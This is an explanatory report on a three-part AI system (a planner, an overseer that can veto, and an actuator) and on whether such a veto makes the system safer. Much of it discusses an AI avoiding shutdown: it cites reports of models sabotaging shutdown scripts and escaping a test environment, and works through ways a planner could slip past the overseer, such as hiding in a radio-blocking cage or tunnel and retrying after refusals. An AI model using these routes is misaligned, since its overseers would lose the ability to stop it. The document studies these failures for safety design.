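# Planner, overseer and actuator: which part of a composite AI system is the agent, and whether a veto makes it safer

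## The three-part system and the question it raises

Engineers can build an AI system from a model that proposes actions, a second model that checks each proposal, and ordinary software or machinery that carries out whatever passes the check. This arrangement interests people who work on AI safety because the check could stop a harmful act before it happens. But discussions of AI risk usually concern an agent and its goals, and people disagree about what the agent is in a system built from separate parts. Some say it is the part that makes the plans, some say it is the whole system, and others think the question has no answer until somebody chooses a level of description.

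A short exchange on LessWrong, a web forum that has long discussed AI risk, offers a simple example of the disagreement. Jonathan Paulson was replying to critics of his post *Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem*, which disputes a well-known argument that AI systems will resist being switched off. In his replies, collected in *All of Jonathan Paulson's Comments + Replies*, he imagines a robot, R, that sends sensory input to an AI and performs the actions the AI recommends. Its makers train a model A to operate R, by any method they like. Alongside A, they train a model B as an "overseer" that approves or rejects each action A recommends. B's job is to reject actions that would disable R's off switch. R itself is hand-coded and learns nothing. After training, A has no direct control over the robot, because every recommendation passes through B.

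From here on, A is the planner, B is the overseer and R is the actuator. Together they make up the composite system. The overseer can veto proposals but cannot make them.

### Training, deployment and frozen models

A trained model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training program sets these weights by running the model on one example after another, scoring the outputs, and slightly adjusting the weights in the direction that would have scored better. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes the models beneath present-day AI agents as products of fairly generic learning algorithms and a great deal of data, with no rules laid down in advance. This is why Paulson says only that the planner "ends up with some goal". The planner's makers choose the scoring, but the finished weights may produce a goal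 they did not intend.

Deployment is the use of the model on real work after training. Developers often stop updating the weights at that point, and the model is then called frozen. A frozen model still responds to its input, and it can take account of earlier events if the input includes a record of them, but success and failure no longer change its weights.

Whether the veto affects the planner's weights depends on when the planner's training stops. In Paulson's set-up, the overseer learns to deal with the planner, while the planner learns to run the robot without a veto. If the planner is frozen before the two are combined, the veto has no influence on its weights. If its makers went on training it with the overseer in place, each rejection would count as a failed attempt, and the weights would shift in response.

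### Why almost any goal gives a reason to stay on

The post sets out to rebut the following argument. Suppose the robot's goal is to fetch a parcel. If somebody switches the robot off halfway, the parcel stays where it is, so the robot has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Much the same reasoning applies to other goals. The general idea is called instrumental convergence, "instrumental" because the thing pursued is a means to something else. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, states it as the thesis that a wide range of ends have common means, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, states the version for power, that agents of many kinds will find power useful for their goals and so will pursue it.

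Let *p* be the robot's chance of fetching the parcel if it keeps running, and *q* its chance if somebody switches it off. Let *s* be the probability that somebody presses the switch, and *c* the chance of success that the robot gives up by disabling the switch first. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability (1 − *s*)*p* + *sq*. If it disables the switch, it succeeds with probability *p* − *c*. Disabling the switch therefore gives the robot a better chance, as the argument requires, whenever *s*(*p* − *q*) is greater than *c*. With *p* at 90%, *q* at 10% and *s* at 5%, *s*(*p* − *q*) is 4 percentage points, so disabling the switch is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of success by less than that.

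Nothing in the inequality is specific to parcels, so the argument covers many other goals. It excludes goals that are served just as well with the machine off, where *p* equals *q*. More importantly, it applies only to a system that can represent its own switch, can affect it, and chooses actions by their effect on the goal.

As evidence against the argument, the post cites AI systems that existed when it appeared, none of which, it claims, resisted being turned off. Its examples are programs that play Go far better than any human and automated trading systems, which their designers take care to make easy to stop. The post also imagines giving a game-playing program a thousand times more data and computing power, and predicts that the program would analyze Go in great depth but still have no concept of being off.

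This is weaker than it looks, because a Go program cannot represent its off switch, so the argument never implied that it would defend one. A commenter in the thread replied that the problem should appear only once AIs are capable enough to manipulate their own off switch. The evidence has also changed. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research reported tests in which language models, including OpenAI's o3, sabotaged a shutdown script and continued their task.

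The post's better argument is that designers can insert ordinary code, or another AI, at any point inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a person. They might add a safety check on every action, or combine several planners trained separately on different data. The post argues that there is no reason to expect such an assembly to behave as though it had one goal, even if some of its parts do. It accepts that a single system acting in the real world might well have the off-switch problem, but doubts that anyone would want to build one. Another forum post, *Against Instrumental Convergence*, disputes the same premise on different grounds. It accepts that a machine built to maximise a simple score would protect itself and gather resources, but denies that most possible minds work like that.

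### Two readings of the same robot

Paulson introduced the three-part robot in the thread to answer an objection. A commenter had pointed to work by the researcher Evan Hubinger on how training can produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach some end, and such a model has a fairly clear goal. Paulson does not deny this, but replies that the model with the goal is different from the machine that acts: "A might have goals, but the system 'A+B+R' does not."

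He then imagines a critic who objects that the planner is the agentic AI and has the goals, while the overseer and the robot's body are just part of the environment the planner has to cope with.

His next remarks don't refute that reading. He gives three reasons for thinking the planner much safer in this arrangement than it would be running the robot alone, and if they hold, they hold on either reading. The planner can do nothing without the overseer's permission. The overseer is as capable as the planner and was trained specifically to deal with it. And the planner was given no information during its own training that it would ever face an overseer.

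These reasons differ in strength. The planner needs permission by construction, provided the actuator ignores everything the overseer has not approved. Equal capability is an assumption, which Paulson relaxes later in the thread. He argues that even an overseer less capable than a human would be worth having, because a model can review a robot's every movement in real time and people cannot. The claim that the planner is unaware of the overseer is the weakest of the three, since even a frozen planner may detect that its proposals keep being refused.

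Ian McKenzie, another participant, doubted that the robot with an overseer would be as capable as the robot without one. If the planner had always disabled the switch during training, it might not know how to do its job when it could no longer disable it. Evan R. Murphy, also a participant, doubted that a major laboratory would adopt the design unless it could compete with simpler agents. Paulson answered that the planner gets the same training either way, and that an overseer roughly doubles the cost of training and running the system, though cheaper compromises are likely. Murphy also raised deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. He thought such a planner could get past an overseer that had no tools for seeing inside it, and he wrote that nobody had tools good enough.

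### What people mean by an agent

Part of the trouble is that "agent" has several established meanings, and they draw the line around the robot in different places.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. An agent consists of a program, which turns perceptions into actions, and the machinery that runs the program. The composite system is then the natural candidate for the agent, with both the planner and the overseer as parts of its program. But the definition also allows a less natural view, in which the planner is the agent, its proposals are its actions, and the overseer is part of the environment that reacts to them.

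Economists use "agent" to mean a rational chooser, someone whose choices are consistent with one another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the person chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some numerical score, which economists call utility. The composite system might pass this test, since the result depends only on the choices and not on how many parts produced them. But *Against Instrumental Convergence* allows that every agent may maximise some utility function. If we can always find such a function after the fact, finding it tells us little about whether the robot will protect its switch.

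The philosopher Daniel Dennett made agency a matter of successful prediction. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a thing supposes that it has beliefs and desires, works out what it would be rational for it to do, and expects it to do that. People take this stance towards a chess program when they expect it to guard its queen. For Dennett, if the strategy predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in detail, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, and no discovery about its internal workings could overturn that. The stance can work for both a whole machine and one of its parts. An observer who reads the planner's proposals might predict them by supposing that the planner wants the parcel. Another observer, who sees only the robot's movements, might predict them better by supposing that the robot wants the parcel and also wants to leave its switch alone.

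Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile rather than looking for a single definition. The profile has seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the dust scores low on these dimensions, yet they see little reason to deny that it is an agent. Paulson's planner would score well on planning and poorly on autonomy, since it acts only with permission. Chai and Railton also say that an organised group can consist of agents and be capable of agency itself. If that is correct, the two readings of the robot are compatible, because the planner could be an agent inside a larger one.

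In this report, "goal" means an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, so that the behaviour would change if other actions led to that outcome. For example, if the robot learns that the parcel has been moved to another room and goes there instead, fetching the parcel was a goal of its behaviour. If it keeps driving to the old spot, it was only following a route. Researchers have built a causal definition of an agent on much the same idea.

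### Three questions and a metal cage

The exchange mixes three questions that need separate answers: what counts as the agent in the composite system, whether the veto lowers the risk of harm, and what each part should aim at. The post moves quickly between them, arguing that because the system has no single goal, it will have no instrumental goals either and so will not resist being shut down.

A case of McKenzie's shows the gap in that reasoning. Suppose the robot's off switch works by radio, and the planner steers the robot into a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The switch still looks reachable to anyone watching, but pressing it does nothing. McKenzie worried about how one would train the overseer. If it learns from people who judge by how things look, it will learn to approve entering the cage. The result is a miss, a harmful proposal that the overseer accepts.

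The robot is in the cage and nobody can stop it, whether we treat the whole system as the agent and say it has no goal, or treat the planner as the agent and the overseer as part of its surroundings. On either reading, an overseer that could recognise that the cage blocks radio signals would have kept the robot out. The planner need not be trying to avoid being switched off. If the parcel happens to be in the cage, the robot becomes unstoppable just by going to fetch it, even if neither the planner nor the whole system has a goal of self-preservation.

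Where agency sits can still affect the odds. If a planner's goal gives it a reason to stay on, and it can work out what the overseer overlooks, it will propose cages more often than would happen by chance. Whether a given system meets these conditions depends on what its planner can do and what its overseer can detect. Establishing this requires examining both models, because calling the whole system goalless does not settle it.

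This also leaves open what the designers should train each part to do. The overseer in the example is instructed only to reject actions that disable the switch, and it could comply perfectly by rejecting everything, since a robot that never moves never damages its switch. Paulson agrees that the overseer has an incentive to hamper the planner. The obvious remedy is to penalise the overseer for each harmless proposal it rejects, but then somebody has to decide how many lost errands a working switch is worth, as well as what "disable" means. An overseer that learns from how the switch looks will approve the cage, while one that learns from whether pressing the switch actually stops the robot has at least a reason to reject it.

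## The view that the whole system acts and need not have a goal

Paulson's claim that the three-part robot has no goal starts from the fact that engineers choose where one software component ends and the next begins, and can inspect, change or stop anything that passes between the two. His examples in *Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem* come from systems that companies already run. Financial firms put a risk check made of simple hard-coded rules between the program that picks trades and the market. An order that breaks one of these rules never reaches the market, however good the reasoning behind it. Many systems also use a heartbeat signal, and a machine shuts itself down if it hasn't received one from its home base for a few seconds.

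McKenzie's metal cage blocks the radio signal that switches the robot off. A heartbeat, which is a regular signal the robot needs to keep running, would solve this problem because the cage would block that signal too and the robot would stop. This works only if the planner can't alter the code that listens for the signal, but nobody has to know the planner's goal, and the overseer doesn't have to understand what the cage does.

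Paulson also thinks that designers can keep each component's work narrow. Someone building an AI to run a company has little reason to train it on the physics of desk chairs when it could study how similar companies fared. He considers working out how to get around an off switch a similar distraction. He allows that some components may still have goals, but he expects them to be too narrow to give the whole machine a reason to protect itself.

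The argument depends heavily on separate training. In Paulson's robot, the planner is trained on one score and the overseer on another, but no score applies to what they do together. If engineers trained both models together on a single score, as they would a single model, dividing the robot into parts would tell us little about its goals.

### How consistent parts can make an inconsistent whole

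Mathematics also gives a reason to doubt that a composite system inherits a goal from its parts. Suppose a robot can reach the next floor by the stairs, the lift or a ramp, and follows the majority vote of three separately trained models. The first model ranks the options stairs, lift, ramp. The second ranks them lift, ramp, stairs, and the third ranks them ramp, stairs, lift. Two of the three prefer the stairs to the lift, two prefer the lift to the ramp, and two prefer the ramp to the stairs. The robot's preferences are therefore circular, although each model's are consistent. No utility function can represent them, since it would have to score the stairs above the lift, the lift above the ramp, and the ramp above the stairs. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in the eighteenth century.

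A system of rational parts need not maximise anything, but it could still disable its off switch. If a working off switch threatens the goals of all three models, they will vote unanimously to disable it, whatever else they disagree about. If instrumental convergence holds, so that models with different goals seek some of the same means, a vote might cancel out their goals but still favour those means.

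Paulson's own robot has only one planner, and a fixed veto doesn't produce cycles. The robot takes the planner's favourite among the actions the overseer allows. It would still follow the parcel to another room, so saying that the system has no goal is too strong, and some critics hold that the composite does act as a maximiser. The more modest claim that the robot need not use every means the planner would use still holds. If disabling the switch became the best way to get the parcel, the planner would propose it, but the robot wouldn't do it, provided the overseer recognised that the proposal would disable the switch.

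### Services instead of a single mind

The engineer Eric Drexler has defended a similar view at much greater length. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects that researchers usually picture superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a single rational mind pursuing its own goals. He prefers to ask what services AI systems provide to their users, such as translation or route planning. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, describes a growing collection of services that would eventually cover every task a general AI could perform, including developing new services. The collection could supply agents to customers who wanted them without having to be an agent itself.

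Part of Drexler's case for safety is that efficient AI systems will be specialised. Designing a vehicle for racing makes it worse at carrying passengers, and he likewise expects developers who count the cost of computing to leave out abilities that a task doesn't need. An efficient translator, for example, would never learn to plan a vehicle's path. Optimising a system more strongly would then make it safer, as long as its task is limited in space, time and scope, and its score penalises resource use and side effects.

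Language models have weakened Drexler's claim that a single general agent would be needlessly complicated to build. One model trained on large amounts of text can translate, write code and draft plans, and developers sell it for all these uses. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged this and said that such agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

Even in 2019, Drexler warned that services working together might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and wrote that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the ideas deserved attention but that he was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Since then, theorists have tried to state formal conditions under which a group of parts is an agent.

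### Planning a trip with an open agency

Drexler later adapted this view to language models in *The Open Agency Model*, which contrasts two designs. A unitary agent holds the goal, makes a plan that people may be unable to read, and carries it out. In an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt, and several generative models write competing proposals. Other models criticise the proposals, and people choose among them. Separate systems with budgets and deadlines then carry out the chosen plan in small steps.

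He gives travel planning as an everyday example. Suppose a woman in Oslo has to be at a conference in Lisbon by noon on Tuesday and can spend €900. She gives this request to several models, or to one model several times with a different random seed each time, and gets back ten itineraries. Producing them commits nobody to anything, and she will discard most of them.

Other models then check the itineraries. One adds up the prices and removes three that cost more than €900. Another removes two that leave 25 minutes to change planes. A third rejects an itinerary solely because it doesn't make clear which airport it uses, in line with Drexler's view that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. The traveller gets a summary of the costs and risks of each of the four remaining itineraries and picks one.

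A booking program now reserves the flights. It has a spending limit, handles only this trip, and reports after each reservation. When it finds that the flight home has sold out, it only reports the failure, and the planning models write new proposals for the return journey.

The goal in this example belongs to the traveller and enters the system as a few lines of text. The planning models lose nothing if she cancels the trip, so the design gives them no reason to resist interruption. They also couldn't do much to resist, since only the booking program can spend money. But the design may not protect her from a bias that the models share. If training had led them all to favour one airline, the critics might find nothing wrong with any single itinerary, and the traveller would choose freely among four itineraries that all favoured that airline. Drexler separates roles but not necessarily systems,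 and stresses that one large model could in principle fill every role. Critics that are copies of the planner may well miss the same errors it does.

A commenter on the proposal worried that parts which mostly behave well can still form a system that doesn't, for example because all of them are under strong pressure to obtain a larger budget. Another commenter replied that every deception would leave a record in the logs, and that people would stop using a model once they caught it deceiving. That helps only if somebody reads the logs and can recognise a deception in them.

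Paulson's robot is a simpler version of this design. It has one planner, whereas the traveller had several, and its overseer can refuse a plan but can't compare it with an alternative. No person checks the plan before the robot acts. This makes the robot faster but much more dependent on the overseer's judgement.

In March 2023 Drexler extended the open agency into what he called role architectures, in which models take on roles such as proposing, evaluating or carrying out a plan, each for a short task with specified inputs and a limited set of actions. He didn't assume the models would be trustworthy, and warned that language models can easily slip into playing a hostile AI because their training text includes many stories about one. But he thought it much easier to make a model behave well in one narrow role than in every possible situation, and if each step has low stakes, a system can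 survive an occasional serious mistake. He was more cautious about lasting memory, which lets one task influence the next, and wanted people to be able to audit its contents.

One reply to Drexler pointed out that a single programmer can turn a language model into something like an agent with a short script that passes the output of one call to the next. Training the model takes hundreds of engineers, but on this account most of the agency comes from the script. This is perhaps the best reason for calling the whole system the agent, since the two trained models can't move the robot without the code that carries messages between the planner, the overseer and the wheels.

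### Four capacities that can come apart

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who credits Drexler as an inspiration, divides agency into four capacities that can be used to describe what each part contributes. He illustrates them with the example of someone who wants a cup of tea.

| Capacity | Making tea | The three-part robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Wanting a cup of tea | The planner's goal, limited by the overseer's rule about the switch |
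| Situational awareness | Knowing where the kettle is | The planner and the overseer, both using the robot's sensors |
| Planning capacity | Working out that the next step is to go downstairs and put the kettle on | The planner |
| Implementation capacity | Having hands and legs | The actuator, once the overseer has accepted a proposal |

These capacities often come from different places. Someone who consults a coach has their own goal and ability to act, but gets the plan from the coach. A company has the goal of making money for its shareholders and can take formal actions such as appointing a chief executive, while its board of directors supplies the understanding and the plans.

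Cotton-Barratt thinks a system could supply useful plans for somebody else's goal without having a goal of its own. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it. If the planner in Paulson's robot were built this way, it would have no reason of its own to disable anything. But Cotton-Barratt allows that it may be hard in practice to build strong, general planning ability without accidentally including a goal.

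Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, are more pessimistic. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that wanting docile tools isn't enough to get them, because training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The incident shows that a model can find a course of action its designers hadn't meant to make available, though a single incident can't establish a general tendency.

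A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's proposal doubted that the four capacities separate cleanly in advanced systems, because an agent's awareness is tied to its goals and its ability to act. What an agent needs to know depends on what it wants, and a capable agent will make plans to find things out. The commenter accepted that the capacities could be in different components, but expected components that had developed together to work better than an arbitrary mixture, citing the behaviour of bureaucracies and some AI applications as support.

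The same difficulty arises with the robot. Suppose the planner doesn't know where the parcel is and proposes opening a door to look. To judge this proposal, the overseer has to consider what the planner might learn and how it could use that knowledge. McKenzie made the related point, in reply to Paulson, that the overseer must model the world at least as well as the planner does, because it has to predict whether the off switch will still be accessible after a whole series of actions. An overseer is expensive because both models need to understand the situation, even if only one does the planning.

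### The argument from competition

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a safe design does little good if everybody buys something else. The essay responds to the idea of "tool AIs", which only provide information and leave people to approve and carry out every action. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the idea, took as his model Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the user free to ignore it.

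Gwern's economic argument is that every improvement in an AI increases the reward for removing its human supervisor, because the human limits how fast the whole system can be. If a trading program and its supervisor each account for half the time that a decision takes, making the program infinitely fast would only double the speed of the whole, because the human's half remains. More generally, if the human accounts for a fraction *h* of the original time, no improvement to the program can make the whole more than 1/*h* times faster, which is Amdahl's law.

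People can also become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, the humans mainly chose among moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, players increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that freedom to act makes a system more intelligent. A model that can choose which examples to learn from, or which part of a picture to examine closely, gets more out of the same data and computing power. Since an agent can always refrain from acting, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, if it has enough data to learn when to refrain.

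Much of this does not apply to Paulson's robot. The robot acts without waiting for a person, so it isn't a tool in Gwern's sense. Its overseer is a model and can speed up along with the planner. If each takes a tenth of a second and both become ten times faster, the overseer still takes half the total time. Choosing training examples is also very different from driving a robot. A designer could let the planner choose its own examples and still check everything it proposes to do in the world.

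The point about refraining does carry over. A planner that needs no permission can do everything a supervised one can, so its best possible score is at least as high. The gap between them is the value of the actions the overseer rejects. If the customer wouldn't want any of these actions, such as disabling the switch, the customer loses nothing. But an overseer may also reject harmless proposals, and these false blocks result in lost work or another round of planning for the customer. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to prefer an accurate overseer to a merely cautious one. It gives them a reason to drop the overseer only if the false blocks and running costs outweigh the harm it prevents.

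Paulson's doubling of the cost comes from an overseer that is as expensive as the planner and checks every proposal. A compromise could be cheaper. If the planner costs 1 per proposal, and the overseer costs *c* per check and checks a fraction *f* of proposals, the total cost per proposal is 1 + *fc*. When *c* and *f* are both 1, the total is 2. If the overseer still checks everything but costs a tenth as much, the total is 1.1.

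A commenter on Drexler's open agency gave a much higher figure, 10 to 20 times the hardware. In that commenter's version, 10 to 20 models answer the same question so that a dishonest answer stands out. Paulson adds only one model, which explains most of the difference. Both figures are rough estimates, not measurements. Paulson's estimate also leaves out the delay, which matters for a robot that has to react quickly, and the work of collecting examples of harmful proposals to train the overseer.

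### Agents on sale in 2025 and 2026

Gwern was right about where the market would go. By 2025, the leading AI companies were selling systems that browse the web, write code and run it. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that companies make AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

But several of these products kept a check between the proposal and the action. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser for a customer. It asked the customer to confirm important steps such as placing an order, and a separate monitoring model could pause the task if something looked suspicious. Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software, asked by default before it changed files or ran commands, though users who found the questions tiresome could turn them off. In March 2026 Anthropic added an intermediate setting, auto mode, in which another model reviews actions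 before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

The newsletter Understanding AI has argued that competition is unlikely to force companies to abandon human review altogether, though one reader called this too optimistic. Claude Code partly supports both views. Its users could stop approving each action, as Gwern would expect, but Anthropic then had a model do the approving instead, as Paulson would recommend. A company might still drop the check where speed matters more, as in high-frequency trading, or where a mistake would harm someone other than the customer.

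OpenAI and Anthropic have now partly answered Murphy's doubt about whether a major laboratory would adopt such a design. Both have sold agents that a second model can stop, so they evidently found the extra cost acceptable. This doesn't confirm Paulson's factor of two, because customers paid for the whole system and its price doesn't show how much was spent on the overseer.

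## The view that the planner is the agent and the veto part of its surroundings

The critic whom Paulson imagined thinks that needing permission doesn't remove the goal of the robot's planner, and that the overseer is just something the planner has to deal with. An employee who needs her manager's signature to order a new laptop is in the same position. If the manager refuses a €3,000 model, she still wants a laptop and will probably come back with a request for a €2,500 one.

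The best argument for this view is based on what each part does. The planner takes in the robot's sensor readings, predicts how different actions would change the world, and searches for a sequence of actions that delivers the parcel. The overseer also predicts consequences, but only for the plan it is given, and it can't start any action. The actuator predicts nothing. If the robot turns left at the end of a corridor, it does so because the planner found a shorter route to the parcel that way, while the overseer's vetoes can explain only why the robot didn't do something else.

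An overseer that vetoes every route through the server room has the same effect on the robot as a lock on the door, and a good planner will look for another route in either case. Engineers who think of the overseer as a lock will ask what the planner will try next, which they have less reason to do if they think the whole system has no goal.

### The dispute over AI that only recommends

Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer worried about AI risk, discussed a similar division of labour by phone and email in May and June 2011 (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). They considered whether a very capable AI would have to act in the world at all. Karnofsky sketched a program that goes through the possible actions one at a time. It predicts each action's outcome from a fixed body of data, scores the outcome by what the user asked for, and keeps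 the best action found so far. At the end it reports that action to the user, but it has no code to carry the action out.

Karnofsky returned to the idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky had co-founded. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces this part of the critique. Karnofsky compared two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. An "agent" then carries out the action, while a "tool" explains the calculation to the user. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky thought it a "category error" to describe a tool as wanting something, and he saw no reason to expect its explanations to deceive anyone.

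Paulson's planner is a tool by these definitions, because it works out an action and reports it. It becomes part of an agent only when engineers connect it to the actuator. If Karnofsky was right, the planner isn't the agent in Paulson's robot, however well it plans.

Yudkowsky replied that a program that recommends plans and a program that carries them out would be much more similar in how they work than in what they do. Both need a model of the world, some representation of what the user wants, and a way to find good plans among far too many to examine one by one. If the recommending program proposes a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, and no human can check the prediction, the designers will want it to give explanations that people understand. But a program that chooses explanations by their effect on the listener is already choosing actions by their consequences, and the designers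 have to specify which effects they want.

*Tools versus agents*, another response to Karnofsky, imagines an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone who read an honest description of both plans would reject the first. But *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people, or make the plan sound as attractive as possible. People also check less as they come to trust the program.

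A commenter on Karnofsky's objection asked exactly what the program predicts when it scores an action. It might predict what would happen if people carried out the action, or what would happen if the program recommended it. These differ when somebody can refuse. Suppose the overseer is certain to reject any plan to disable the off switch. A planner that scores the plan as if the robot were going to carry it out will still propose it. A planner that scores the results of recommending the plan will predict the refusal, give the plan a low score and look for one the overseer won't reject.

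This seems to me the crux of the dispute.

The system Karnofsky sketches makes the first kind of prediction, and Yudkowsky worries about programs that make the second. Paulson doesn't say which kind his planner makes.

Tallinn had a different objection, which applies to both kinds. He pointed out that somebody could connect a program that only answers questions to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. In his example, the master program keeps asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. The combination could be catastrophic even though the master program needs almost no intelligence and the question-answering program needs no goal. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop was probably, though not definitely, easy to add. But he compared it to connecting Google Maps to the controls of a car, which he thought no reasonable person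 would find tempting.

Companies have since found it very tempting to connect models to web browsers and command lines. Karnofsky had changed his mind about the wider issue long before they did so. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying about the risks, and that the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of them. He changed his view partly because he got to know the field better.

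### What the search finds after a ban

Yudkowsky calls what a planner does after a refusal the "nearest unblocked strategy". The entry of that name on Arbital, a reference site to which he contributed, describes a program that ranks X as the best thing to do. If its programmers add a penalty that they think covers everything bad about X, the program may then choose whatever is most similar to X without triggering the penalty.

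The main example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the list of prohibited substances, and it considers inventing one that isn't on the list. After they ban it from giving people drugs of any kind, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Each penalty seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to think of something the programmers didn't.

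Arbital gives three conditions for expecting this pattern. The program must be searching for something, so that whatever made X attractive can make a similar plan attractive too. There must be too many similar plans for anyone to list. And the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they value. The real world meets the second condition, but noughts and crosses doesn't, because anyone can check all nine squares and see that no other square works just like the centre. Forbidding a move doesn't remove the reason behind it. If a bad chess program keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason, and its programmers forbid this, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

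Paulson's robot plausibly meets all three conditions. Its planner searches for ways to fetch the parcel, a building offers many routes and methods, and McKenzie's metal cage shows how hard it is to define a usable off switch. But unlike a penalty, a veto doesn't change the planner's own score. The planner still ranks the forbidden plan first and would return to it if somebody removed the overseer.

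The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with much of this in a comment, but took it as a reason not to build such systems. He thought that maximising an explicit goal while ruling out a few bad solutions was so clearly doomed that he expected reasonable people to work on other designs, such as AIs guided by what a person would approve of. Yudkowsky suspected that those designs would also maximise something once somebody worked out the details.

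Paulson's robot looks similar to the design Christiano dismissed, but with the exceptions in a separate model. Unlike a list of penalties, though, a trained overseer can generalise from its training examples, so it may recognise a dangerous plan that nobody thought to list. How reliably overseers do this needs to be measured.

Yudkowsky suggests listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not do. An overseer built this way would accept only the kinds of plan it recognised as safe. It would probably keep the robot out of a metal cage even without understanding radio, because cages would be unfamiliar. It would also wrongly block more plans, since many unfamiliar plans are harmless.

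### Four plans and one overseer

A small example shows how much depends on whether the planner can try again. Suppose the robot's off switch works by radio, and the planner has found four plans. The number for each plan measures how well it serves the planner's goal.

- The robot disables its off switch and then fetches the parcel (10).
- It fetches the parcel through a metal-lined tunnel and stays there, leaving the switch in place but out of reach of any signal (9).
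- It fetches the parcel along the ordinary corridor, where the switch works (7).
- It stays idle, which needs no permission (0).

The overseer correctly rejects the first plan. It misjudges the second, because the robot never touches the switch, and it accepts the third.

| Arrangement | Proposals, in order | What the robot does | Worth to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | Disable the switch | Disables the switch | 10 |
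| This overseer, one proposal and no retry | Disable the switch | Stays idle | 0 |
| This overseer, with retries | Disable the switch, tunnel | Takes the tunnel | 9 |
| A perfect overseer, with retries | Disable the switch, tunnel, corridor | Takes the corridor | 7 |

With retries, the planner loses only one point out of ten under the imperfect overseer. For the robot's owner, the tunnel is about as bad as having no overseer, since in both cases nobody can switch the robot off. Under a perfect overseer, the planner loses three points, and the owner gets the parcel and can still switch the robot off.

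The last two rows follow the same rule. With enough retries, the robot carries out the plan the planner values most among those the overseer accepts, which include staying idle. This is constrained maximisation, like a shopper buying the best bicycle she can get for €500. The composite system therefore behaves as if it had the planner's goal under a constraint, and an observer could predict its choice from that goal and the overseer's verdicts. This supports the critic's reading. It also means that the robot can still carry out a plan for avoiding shutdown whenever the overseer fails to recognise it.

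When the planner makes only one proposal, the composite doesn't behave like this. Suppose the robot stays idle at first, and engineers then put its radio receiver behind a hard plastic cover. The cover lets signals through but stops the robot from disabling its switch. The planner now ranks the tunnel highest and proposes it, the overseer accepts, and the robot goes in, where nobody can stop it. The improvement to the switch has therefore made the composite less safe.

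A maximiser would not change its choice in this way. If staying idle was the best of four plans, it must still be the best after somebody removes one of the other three. No ranking of the plans can produce both choices, so Paulson's claim that the system has no goal of its own is much closer to the truth here. The robot will still fetch the parcel whenever the planner's first proposal is acceptable, but it doesn't pursue the parcel consistently. The earlier description of the robot as taking the planner's favourite permitted action is correct only if the planner can try again.

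The hand-written code can provide for retries in several ways. It might request a ranked list from the planner and show the overseer one entry at a time, run the planner again with some randomness, or add the refusal to the planner's input and request something else. If it does none of these, a frozen planner with the same input may keep producing the same rejected proposal, and the robot will stay idle however many attempts it has. As with Tallinn's master program, a few lines of simple code can determine whether the system pursues a goal.

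The risk also depends on how many times the planner can retry. Suppose the overseer has a 5% chance of accepting any given harmful plan, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one is then about 14% for three different harmful plans and about 64% for twenty. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because an overseer that recognises one attack on the switch will probably recognise similar ones. But limiting retries takes little effort, and it reduces the risk even if nobody knows which plans the overseer misjudges.

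### A planner that never met the overseer

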